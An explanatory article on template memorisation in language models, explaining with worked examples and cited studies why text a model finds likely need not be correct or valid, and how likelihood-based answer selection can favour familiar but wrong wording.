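# Template memorisation in language models: why a likely answer need not be a valid one

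## What does it mean for a model to find a text likely?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it learns to give high probability to text that resembles that writing. Text can resemble the training data in wording and layout as much as in content, so a line of arithmetic or a step in an argument can get a high probability even if a number in it is wrong. Template memorisation is the strong form of this effect, in which the model has learned a frequent pattern so thoroughly that it predicts the pattern even where the resulting statement is false. This matters because developers use a model's probabilities to choose between its answers, to judge how far to trust an answer, and sometimes to decide what to reward in further training.

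### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the idea with the phrase "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" and "clear" should each get a fair share of the probability and "refrigerator" almost none. The probability of a whole text, called its likelihood, is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given all the tokens before it.

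Suppose a user asks "What is 7 times 8?" and the model answers "It is 56." in four tokens, with these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given all that precedes it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| is | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| 56 | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| . | 0.9 | −0.105 |
| Whole answer | 0.144 (product) | −1.938 (sum) |

The last figure, −1.938, is the log-likelihood. Software adds the logarithms of the probabilities because the product of several hundred probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the text is more probable.

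Every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than one, so long texts get low likelihoods merely for being long. For example, an answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a likelihood of about 0.122. This is below the 0.144 of "It is 56.", although the typical token in the longer answer is much easier to predict. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. The short answer then scores −0.485 and the long one −0.105, so the long one ranks higher. The division also makes a single wrong token matter less in a longer text. If "54" had a probability of 0.1 in the place of "56", the wrong answer's log-likelihood would be 1.386 lower, a drop of 0.347 per token over four tokens. In a solution of two hundred tokens, the same error would lower the average by only 0.007.

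Perplexity expresses the same information in another form, with lower perplexity corresponding to higher likelihood. The Hugging Face documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For the four-token answer, this is e^0.485, or 1.62, which means the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it had been choosing evenly among 1.62 options.

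*N-gram Language Models* gives a toy example of how a model can reach a low perplexity. A language has three words, red, blue and green, and the test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text. A second model, trained on data in which red was very common, gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, and its perplexity is 1.89. The second model predicts the text better because red is common in both the test text and its training data.

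### Likely, fluent, correct and valid

The probability a model gives a text depends on what people happened to write. Jurafsky and Martin compute sentence probabilities from questions people asked a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, using only the frequencies of adjacent word pairs. "I want English food" gets a probability of 0.000031, while "I want Chinese food" gets about 0.00019. The second sentence is no truer or better English than the first, but its probability is about six times higher because users asked for Chinese food more often.

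Likelihood is also only indirectly related to grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on two hidden things, the message the writer wanted to convey and whether the writer made an error in wording it. A common message with an error can therefore be more probable than a rare message without one. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people mostly write about a single moon. The framework predicts that no probability threshold will cleanly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a mixed collection, but that probability is informative within a minimal pair, two sentences with nearly the same message of which one contains a single error. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs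 in English and Chinese supported these predictions. Beyond grammar too, comparing two likelihoods is probably most useful when the texts differ only in the property being studied.

Simple arithmetic shows that a text can be fluent, correct or likely without being all three. "Seven times eight is fifty-four" is fluent, meaning grammatical and natural to read, but incorrect. "Seven, eight times, fifty-six it make" is correct but not fluent. "4,817 times 6 is 28,902" is both fluent and correct, yet as a whole it is an unlikely text, because nothing before 4,817 makes that number more probable than thousands of others. "Two plus two is five" is false, but George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* made it a stock phrase, so a model could easily give it a higher probability than the true statement about 4,817.

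A solution is correct if its final answer matches the true one. A step is valid if it follows from what the problem gives and from the steps before it. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is the right answer, but the step is invalid. Crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong, since 13/34 is about 0.38. A solution can also end with a valid step and still be wrong. In "17 + 8 = 24, and 24 × 2 = 48", the multiplication follows from the step before it, but the answer is wrong because 17 + 8 is 25.

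A correct answer is thus weak evidence of valid reasoning, and a model can reach one without reasoning at all. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from two other processes. Memorisation is the exact retrieval of stored wording. What the paper calls comprehension is prediction from learned associations between words, which still works when the phrasing changes. Many questions on logical fallacies in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, ask for a definition. If the definition was in the training text, a model can pick the right option without working anything out.

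### What counts as a template

A template is a recurring pattern with slots that different words or numbers can fill. The most abstract kind, a syntactic template, is a sequence of parts of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only one word, but both run article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. An arithmetic line such as "*a* times *b* is *c*" fixes the words and leaves three slots for numbers, and the first two numbers determine the correct number for the third slot. A whole type of problem can also be a template. For example, a problem may give the speeds of two trains that set out towards each other from towns some distance apart, and ask when they meet. The towns and numbers change from one textbook to the next, but the wording and the method of solution stay much the same.

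Templates have been measured at the level of syntax. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) ran a part-of-speech tagger over model outputs and collected the most frequent tag sequences. They mainly studied OLMo-7B Instruct because its training data was public, which let them look for the source of each template. They listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a random sample of 10 billion tokens from the pre-training data. About 75% of OLMo's templates were on the list, compared with about a third of randomly chosen six-tag sequences that were not templates. When the fine-tuning data was included, the figures were 76% and 35%.

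Those last two numbers appear in the paper's abstract, which gives the 35% for human-authored text, but the detailed results give it for the random sequences. In those results, templates from human writing appear in the training data about as often as the model's own do. The pre-training sample contains 73% of them, and the figure rises to 78% with the fine-tuning data included. People and models seem to use the same set of templates.

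Models use templates more often than people do. When Shaib and colleagues had a range of models summarise film reviews, 95% of the outputs contained at least one six-tag template, compared with 38% of the human-written texts in the same collection. OLMo's rate stayed between about 96% and 98% under all the settings they used to make its word choice more varied. In summaries of medical evidence, which are formulaic whoever writes them, the rates were close, at 88% for models and 83% for people.

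They also measured how likely the model found text that matched a template. By the first saved version of OLMo, after 4 billion tokens of training, average perplexity had dropped to around 200 on this text but only to around 500 on other sequences of equal length. The templates kept their advantage for the rest of training. So a common template raises the probability of the words that fill it, but the experiment did not test whether those words were true.

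### Is this memory or generalisation?

Most research on memorisation concerns exact copying. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) use a standard test for this, in which the model is given the first 32 tokens of a training passage and passes if it produces the next 32 exactly. They found that passages pass for different reasons. Some, like software licences, occur many times in the training data. Others follow a pattern with one obvious continuation, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", and a model that has learned the pattern can reproduce such a passage perfectly even if it never appeared in training. The smallest models they studied, with 70 million parameters, extended such patterns almost as well as the largest, with 12 billion.

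In template memorisation, unlike verbatim memorisation, the model repeats a sentence pattern but can change the words or numbers that fill it. Shaib and colleagues repeated the copying test on OLMo but counted a match whenever the parts of speech agreed, and the share of memorised passages rose from 5.3% to 6.4%. The extra cases were often swaps of synonyms or numbers. In one case, the training text and the model's output used the same words to give the average industrial rent in a place called Peterson, but one figure was $13.92 per square foot and the other was $5.94. An exact-match test would not count this as memorisation. For someone who wants to know the rent, a familiar sentence with a different figure may be worse than an obvious failure.

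One can fairly object to calling any of this memory. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) gives the usual definitions, under which a model memorises when it reproduces a sequence from its training data exactly, and generalises when it uses underlying patterns to produce something new. By these definitions, filling a frequent pattern with new words is generalisation, which is what developers want from a model.

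The best-known formal definition of memorisation sides with the objector. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, ask how much worse a model would predict a document if that document had been missing from its training data:

mem(*x*) = average accuracy on *x* of models whose training data included *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models whose training data did not

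To estimate this, they trained 400 small models on each of three collections of text, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, and measured next-token accuracy. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, so models predicted it well only if it was in their training data. An automatically written notice about new stock options, one of many that differ in little more than the company name and prices, scored 0.036. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), because removing one copy of a template changes little when the others remain.

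Later work suggests that much of what passes for verbatim memorisation is of this common kind. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split the probability of a continuation *s* after a beginning *p* by Bayes' rule:

P(*s* | *p*) = P(*s*) × P(*p* | *s*) / P(*p*)

The left side can be high because *s* is probable after almost anything, or because *p* in particular makes it probable. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because John Doe is a common placeholder name. In the largest models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the older test labels as memorised were common in this way. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports a similar overlap in program code. One model completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word,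 but a reference model with less exposure to them completed 1.2%.

So the objector is right that a model does not need any particular document to predict a template. But the counterfactual test removes one document and leaves its near-copies in place. Removing every stock-options notice at once would be a different experiment, and accuracy on such notices would presumably fall. The definition also concerns where a prediction came from, not whether it is true, and a pattern that a model has generalised from ten thousand examples can still be wrong in the next case. That error could equally be called overgeneralisation. Tiwari and colleagues' split is also useful here because, if an answer's probability comes mostly from P(*s*), the details of the question have contributed little to it.

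### Choosing among several answers

Because a model can produce many solutions to one problem, its users often need a way to choose. A verifier is any procedure that scores or accepts candidate solutions, such as a teacher checking against an answer key, a program that redoes the arithmetic, a second model, or the likelihood the original model assigns to the solution. Best-of-N selection draws N solutions and keeps the one with the highest verifier score. Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, ignores the working and takes the most common final answer.

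If five attempts at 7 times 8 end in 56, 56, 54, 56 and 48, a majority vote picks 56. Best-of-N with likelihood as the verifier picks the answer from the most probable text, which could be 54. Experiments are needed to measure how often that answer is correct.

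## Why does training for likelihood favour familiar patterns?

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the training text as probable as possible. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. Correct content helps only where it makes the next token easier to predict, and in most lines of text the wording accounts for far more tokens than the facts do.

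### What the training objective measures

Let *p* be the distribution that the training text comes from and *q* the distribution that the model represents. Given *N* training texts, maximum-likelihood training looks for the model that makes this sum as large as possible:

log *q*(*x*₁) + log *q*(*x*₂) + … + log *q*(*x*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

Dividing the sum by *N* and changing its sign gives an average loss per text. With enough text, the average approaches a quantity called the cross-entropy, where Σ runs over all possible texts:

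H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

Adding and subtracting log *p*(*x*) inside the sum splits it into two terms:

H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

The first term is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p* to *q*, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) give this relation for models of images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, and it also holds for text. Since a text's probability is a product over its tokens, the same split applies to the next token after every beginning. The best possible model therefore gives each next token a probability equal to its frequency after that beginning in the corpus distribution.

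Suppose that in a collection of letters the word "Yours" is followed by "sincerely" 70% of the time, "truly" 20% and "faithfully" 10%. The entropy of the next word is 0.802 nats, which is the lowest cross-entropy a model can reach. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a cross-entropy of 1.099. A model that gives "sincerely" 0.9 and each of the others 0.05 does better, at 0.972, but only the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 bring the loss down to 0.802. The loss depends on how often each word appears and the probability the model gives it, not on whether the writers were sincere.

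Neither term measures validity. If the corpus gives conflicting answers to a question, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability that matches how often it appears. Training does favour true statements indirectly, because people mostly try to write them and because learning a rule can help predict many lines at once. A model that can multiply will predict the last number in a line of multiplication better than a model that cannot. But that number may be one token in twenty, and the loss counts every token equally. Learning a common wording lowers the loss on every line that uses it, perhaps millions of them, whereas the product of two particular four-digit numbers may occur only once. This fits the finding by Shaib and colleagues that the first saved version of OLMo already predicted templates comparatively well.

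The divergence also penalises missing real text far more than allowing false text. If the model gives zero probability to a text that does occur, the loss is infinite. If it puts a tenth of its probability on false texts that never occur, the loss on every real text rises by only −ln 0.9, or 0.105. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) illustrate this by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data that forms several separate clusters. Likelihood training spreads the bell over all the clusters and the empty space between them, while two other training objectives fit one cluster well and ignore the rest. Similarly, a sentence pattern that accepts any number in its slot covers all the true lines with little added loss, but it also covers many false ones.

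In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) base a prediction on the mismatch between what developers train a model to do and what people use it for. They view a model doing arithmetic as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". They argue that such a system should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks with exactly one right answer, and their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supported this. They leave later training on instructions out of their analysis, conjecturing that next-token training shapes a model more because it lasts much longer.

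### Separating the template from its slots

Because a log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, one can add up the template tokens and the slot tokens separately. For a solution *y* to a question *x*, with *T* the positions of the template tokens and *S* the positions of the slots:

log P(*y* | *x*) = Σ over *T* of log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y* before *j*) + Σ over *S* of log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y* before *j*)

Two lines of working for the same sum each contain 19 template tokens and one digit. The first uses familiar wording, so the model gives each template token a probability of 0.95, but the digit is wrong and gets 0.2. The second uses unusual wording, so each template token gets 0.6, but the digit is right and gets 0.7. These numbers are invented. The third row combines the familiar wording with the right digit, assuming the digits keep their probabilities when the wording changes.

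| Line | Template part | Slot part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording, wrong digit | −0.975 | −1.609 | −2.584 |
| Unusual wording, right digit | −9.706 | −0.357 | −10.062 |
| Familiar wording, right digit | −0.975 | −0.357 | −1.331 |

The wrong line's total log-probability is 7.478 higher than that of the right line in the unusual wording, which makes the wrong line about 1,770 times as likely. Normalising for length does not change the ranking because both lines have 20 tokens. The average log-probability per token is −0.129 for the wrong line and −0.503 for the right one. With the template fixed, the right digit has a probability of 0.7 and the wrong digit 0.2, so the right digit is 3.5 times as likely.

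Three template tokens are enough to produce the reversal, because each favours the familiar line by ln(0.95/0.6), or 0.46, while the right digit favours the unusual line by only 1.25. Better arithmetic would not necessarily prevent it. With 19 template tokens, even if the model gave the right digit in the unusual line a probability of 1, the wrong familiar line would still score higher unless its digit had a probability below about 1 in 6,200.

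The imaginary model is fairly good at this sum. When it writes a line itself, it chooses the digit after the preceding words are in place, so it would write the right digit 70% of the time in either wording. The problem arises when a program compares finished lines that differ in wording as well as content. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem for grammar by using minimal pairs, which keep the message nearly constant. For arithmetic, one would keep the template constant.

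In real solutions, the template and the content overlap. "Therefore" is a stock word in proofs, but it also asserts that one statement follows from another, so it belongs partly to both. The digit's probabilities may also change with the wording, since some phrases often appear with a particular number.

Researchers working on image models had already found that likelihood can be a poor guide to quality. Theis and colleagues consider a model that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood on real images is at most ln 100, or 4.61, below that of the good model, whereas different models of even small 32-by-32 images can differ by thousands. A table of stored training images produces perfect-looking samples but predicts new images badly. Nalisnick and colleagues trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs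 of things such as dogs and trucks, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where lower values mean higher likelihood. That is a difference of about 3,300 bits per image in favour of pictures unlike any in the training set. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs than to house numbers. Images have no slots that hold true or false digits, so these results are only a precedent, but in both cases the large total likelihood hides the part that matters to the user.

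### When one answer has many wordings

A correct answer can also get a low probability because it can be worded in many ways. The probabilities of all possible texts after a question must add up to one, so each alternative wording leaves less for the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied this in multiple-choice tests, where a program usually picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability. One question asks what a man who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model will put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not an option, leaving little for "Whirlpool bath". GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, picked "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada"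 when the experimenters wrote the right option as "U.S. of A."

Their correction divides out how probable the wording would have been anyway:

score(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | *x*_domain)

Here *x* is the question and *x*_domain is a short neutral beginning that fits any question of the same kind. For "The bar closed because", the neutral beginning is "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", although bars usually close at a fixed hour. Dividing each phrase's probability by its probability after "because" alone reversed the order. The logarithm of this ratio is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information. It removes the part of a text's probability that does not depend on what came before, which is much the same as P(*s*) in the split by Tiwari and colleagues.

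In the worked example, this correction could cancel the template's effect completely. Suppose that after a neutral beginning the model still gives each familiar template token a probability of 0.95 and each unusual one 0.6, and gives every digit 0.1. The wrong line then scores 0.2/0.1, or 2, and the right line scores 0.7/0.1, or 7, which restores the ratio of 3.5 to 1. The effect of real templates would cancel less completely, because the question itself usually makes some wordings more probable than others.

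Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 question sets with models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. It gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 model got 33.2% right with plain likelihood, 43.8% with length-normalised likelihood and 58.0% with the correction.

But the correction can also discard useful information. On the easier part of ARC, a collection of school science questions, the largest model scored 73.5% with plain likelihood and 63.3% with the correction. Many of the right options were stock textbook sentences, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing in the air. A familiar textbook sentence is more often true than a random alternative, so dividing by its familiarity removes part of the evidence for it.

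It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from ending the competition between wordings. To remove this competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that the options came first and the model scored the same final sentence each time. The wording of an option then mattered much less. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-likelihoods of about −16 and −20 as answers, but when they came first, the final sentence scored about −12 after either one. They treat the results as evidence that competition is the main reason plain likelihood scores poorly. But in their results, reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain likelihood for four of the eight models, left one unchanged and lowered three, including the largest. The reversed sentences may also have been less natural, so the test is not conclusive either way.

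*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition cannot matter. It measures competition as the total probability of the options' unlisted synonyms. If all unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the two leading options, assigning that probability to the options cannot change which one wins. For example, if one option has a probability of 0.6, another has 0.3 and everything else has 0.1, the first option wins however the 0.1 is assigned. If the probabilities are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, a different option might win.

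Unlike the name of a city, a full solution, such as a page of algebra, can usually be written in an enormous number of ways, each with a tiny probability. Suppose the right answer has ten wordings with probability 0.07 each, and the wrong answer has one wording with probability 0.1. When sampled, the model gives the right answer seven times as often as the wrong one, yet the single most probable text is wrong. Majority voting avoids this problem because it counts final answers, so all ten wordings count towards the right one.

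### Would a perfect model give false text no probability?

One could object that if the training text contained no errors, the optimum *q* = *p* would give every error a probability of zero, so likelihood would separate valid from invalid text perfectly. On this view, bad data and unfinished training are at fault, and the objective is sound.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accept the premise but point out that reaching *q* = *p* would take an impractical amount of data. Their theorem covers models that fall short of it. They treat the model as a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and they prove that a model that classifies poorly must also generate errors.

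In the version without prompts, there is a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors, neither of them empty. The training distribution contains only valid texts, so *p*(*V*) = 1. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that *q* gives to *E*. The classification test consists half of texts drawn from *p* and half of errors drawn from *E* with equal chances. The classifier accepts a text *x* if *q*(*x*) > 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). For any such *p* and any base model *q*:

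err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the probability that *q* gives to all texts above the threshold and the probability that *p* gives to the same texts. The version with prompts assumes that training and use draw prompts from the same distribution. For each prompt *c* it has sets *V_c* and *E_c* of valid and erroneous responses, and the classifier accepts a response if its probability given the prompt exceeds 1/min|*E_c*|, where the minimum is over prompts. The errors in the test are then random wrong responses to randomly drawn prompts, δ uses the new threshold, and the bound becomes:

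err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|*V_c*| / min|*E_c*| − δ

The proof without prompts considers texts above and below the probability threshold of 1/|*E*| separately. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|*E*| under the model but only 1/(2|*E*|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts, which carry all of the training distribution's probability there. The model's total probability below the threshold is the same to within δ. At most |*V*| valid texts share this probability, with at most 1/|*E*| each, so any amount beyond |*V*|/|*E*| falls on errors.

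The bound can be close to the true error rate. Suppose a model must give the birthdays of people who never appear in its training data, and the training distribution always answers with a date. Ignoring leap years, each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that has learned only the sentence pattern gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and err_iiv is 1/2. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 0.9945. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 0.9973.

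Such a model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but likelihood training discourages this. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor *s* and then rescaling the total to one. At *s* = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to *s* has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in *s* lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change has not finished training. Further training with rewards can break this calibration, and so can the model's design. For example, a program that looks up a fixed list of answers, uses a calculator and otherwise declines to answer would never make an error in this sense.

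The theorem does not refute the objection for a perfect model. With *q* = *p*, δ is zero, and the classifier's only mistakes are valid texts too rare to pass the threshold. There are at most |*V*| of these, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so 2 × err_iiv is at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, and the bound permits an error rate of zero. The theorem does show that a perfect model's probabilities must distinguish valid texts from plausible errors. The bound can also become uninformative when prompts differ greatly. If one prompt has thousands of valid responses and another has only a few possible errors, the ratio max|*V_c*|/min|*E_c*| exceeds one and the inequality holds for any error rate.

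For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound. Suppose each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and let *sr* be the share of *N* training examples whose question receives an answer only once. Then with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ *sr* − 2/min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* informally states that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model should get at least 20% of all birthday facts wrong. The correction terms lower this bound noticeably when there is less data. With *sr* = 0.2 and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays is about 8% after a million examples and about 18% after a hundred million.

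Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached a similar result for text without prompts. One of its bounds weakened as the corpus grew, leaving open the possibility that enough data would remove the errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, close this gap within the same framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They show that a model with a rate above zero will, with high probability, also produce some falsehoods, and that more data alone cannot eliminate them. Filling a known template with new words is innovation in this sense. But the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for multiplication, because the rules of multiplication determine which unseen products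 are right.

A different part of Kalai and colleagues' analysis, on models that cannot represent the pattern, therefore better explains errors in reasoning. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the two words before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give the endings the same probabilities for both sentences and errs at least half the time. It has learned the template correctly, but the word that determines how to fill the slot comes too early for it to use. Modern models use far more of the preceding text, but the same failure would occur whenever the model cannot compute what the slot depends on.

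The inequality also supports the use of likelihood, if one rearranges it to bound the classifier instead of the model:

err_iiv ≤ (err + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ) / 2

A well-calibrated base model that errs in 10% of its outputs must classify at least about 95% of the test correctly, provided that plausible errors greatly outnumber valid texts. So a good base model's probabilities contain information about validity. But the test's errors are chosen at random, and most are easy to reject. A mistake to which the model assigns high probability is still only one of the |*E*| errors in the test, however often the model makes it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that likelihood can separate valid from invalid solutions among those the model actually writes.

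## When does a wrong answer get as much probability as the right one?

The error bound from Kalai and colleagues assumes training text without errors. Real training text contains many errors, including wrong answers to questions that other pages answer correctly. The loss on those questions is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the text. But the model has to generalise to answer new questions of the same kind, and a true rule might generalise better than a collection of mistakes. To test this, researchers have trained small models from scratch on text with planted errors.

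### Random errors and consistent false rules

For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) used a program to write mathematics exercises, such as factoring, solving equations and differentiating. The main training corpus has 5,000 problems, and each appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution to 3(2x + 5) − 4x expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and simplifies the expression to 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random, so the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In another version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem contain the same mistake, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns the bracket into 6x + 5 and the answer into 2x + 5.

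The usual test compares the probabilities that the trained model gives to the two solutions. With random errors, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. Much of that figure comes from the way the test works. Suppose a model merely copies the frequencies in its training text. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among all the wrong answers that the error generator could have written:

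| Possible wrong answers | Probability of each | Correct answer's share against one of them | Correct answer's share against all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 90.9% | 50% |

With four or ten possible wrong answers, the correct answer is more probable than each of them, even though half of the model's probability is on errors. A consistent false rule allows only one wrong answer per problem. The pairwise test would therefore make random errors look easier to reject than consistent ones, even if the model only copied frequencies in both cases.

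Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the generator can produce. For a problem *x* with correct solution *c* and a set *E* of possible wrong solutions:

share = P(*c* | *x*) / [P(*c* | *x*) + Σ over *E* of P(*e* | *x*)]

A model that copies corpus frequencies gives correct solutions exactly 50% of the probability here, because the corpus contains as many wrong solutions as correct ones. This holds however the wrong half is split among different wrong solutions. A share above 50% means that the model gives correct solutions more probability than their frequency in the corpus.

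At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was 59.0%, 9 points above the 50% level for copying. Measured by pair accuracy, the excess had appeared to be 37.4 points. When the correct solution's probability was compared with that of the one error in the corpus, its share was 77.6%, an excess of 27.6 points. Krestnikov also built a second corpus, in which each problem appears with only one solution, correct half of the time. The table shows the correct solution's share for both corpora.

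| Parameters | Main corpus, random errors | Second corpus, random errors | Second corpus, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main corpus, only the largest models favoured correct solutions over random errors, and the share against consistent errors was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being about half a token shorter on average. The second corpus also gives a real example of the flaw in pairwise comparison. The smallest models had a share of 50.2%, which indicates no preference, yet they gave the correct solution the higher probability in 76.3% of pairs.

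The small models' low shares may reflect weak mathematics rather than a preference for errors, since a model that cannot do the mathematics also spreads its probability over wrong answers. In a control experiment with no false solutions in the training text, the ideal share was 100%, but models with 3.5 million parameters reached only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million. A small preference for correct answers could therefore go unnoticed in the small models. The size at which the preference appears also depends on the test. In another set of runs, scored on problems absent from the training text, the share against random errors was clearly above 50% only in models with at least 418 million parameters. A model of nearly the same size but an older design reached 51.2%.

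Random errors are still less harmful than consistent ones to someone who uses the model, because they spread probability over many wrong answers. If the right answer has half of the probability and ten wrong answers share the other half, the right answer is the most probable single answer, and a majority vote would find it too. A consistent error would put that whole other half on one wrong answer. When models with 86 million parameters wrote out solutions, always choosing the most probable next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems and those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%.

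When wrong solutions follow a consistent rule, which answer gets the higher probability depends largely on how often each appears in training. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models gave it the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, they did so in 90% of pairs. Pairwise comparison is fair here because there is only one wrong answer. Random errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, matching the training frequencies would give the correct solution a 20% share, but at 86 million parameters its share was 36.1%.

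### When the model can predict the mistake

Krestnikov originally explained these results by compression. Predicting a text well lets you store it in less space, so one can think of training as a search for a short description of the corpus. A correct rule and a consistent false rule both have short descriptions, whereas thousands of unrelated mistakes need a long one. If compression causes the preference for correct answers, that preference should grow as the false system needs a longer description.

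Two experiments appeared to show that the preference for correct answers grows with the description length of the false rule, until Krestnikov counted all the possible wrong answers. In one, the program picked the rule for each error at random from a list. As the list grew from two rules to ten, pair accuracy rose from 79.1% to 90.1%, but the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. In the other, the false rule used a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. As the table grew, the correct answer's share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible errors. A longer table made the particular error harder to predict without moving probability to the correct answer. In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws the claim about description length and treats compression as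 an interpretation that the experiments did not measure.

The table with a single constant was an exception. It amounts to one consistent false rule, yet the correct answer got 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. A false rule can therefore be consistent and still get less probability than the correct answer. Krestnikov leaves open which property of this rule caused the difference.

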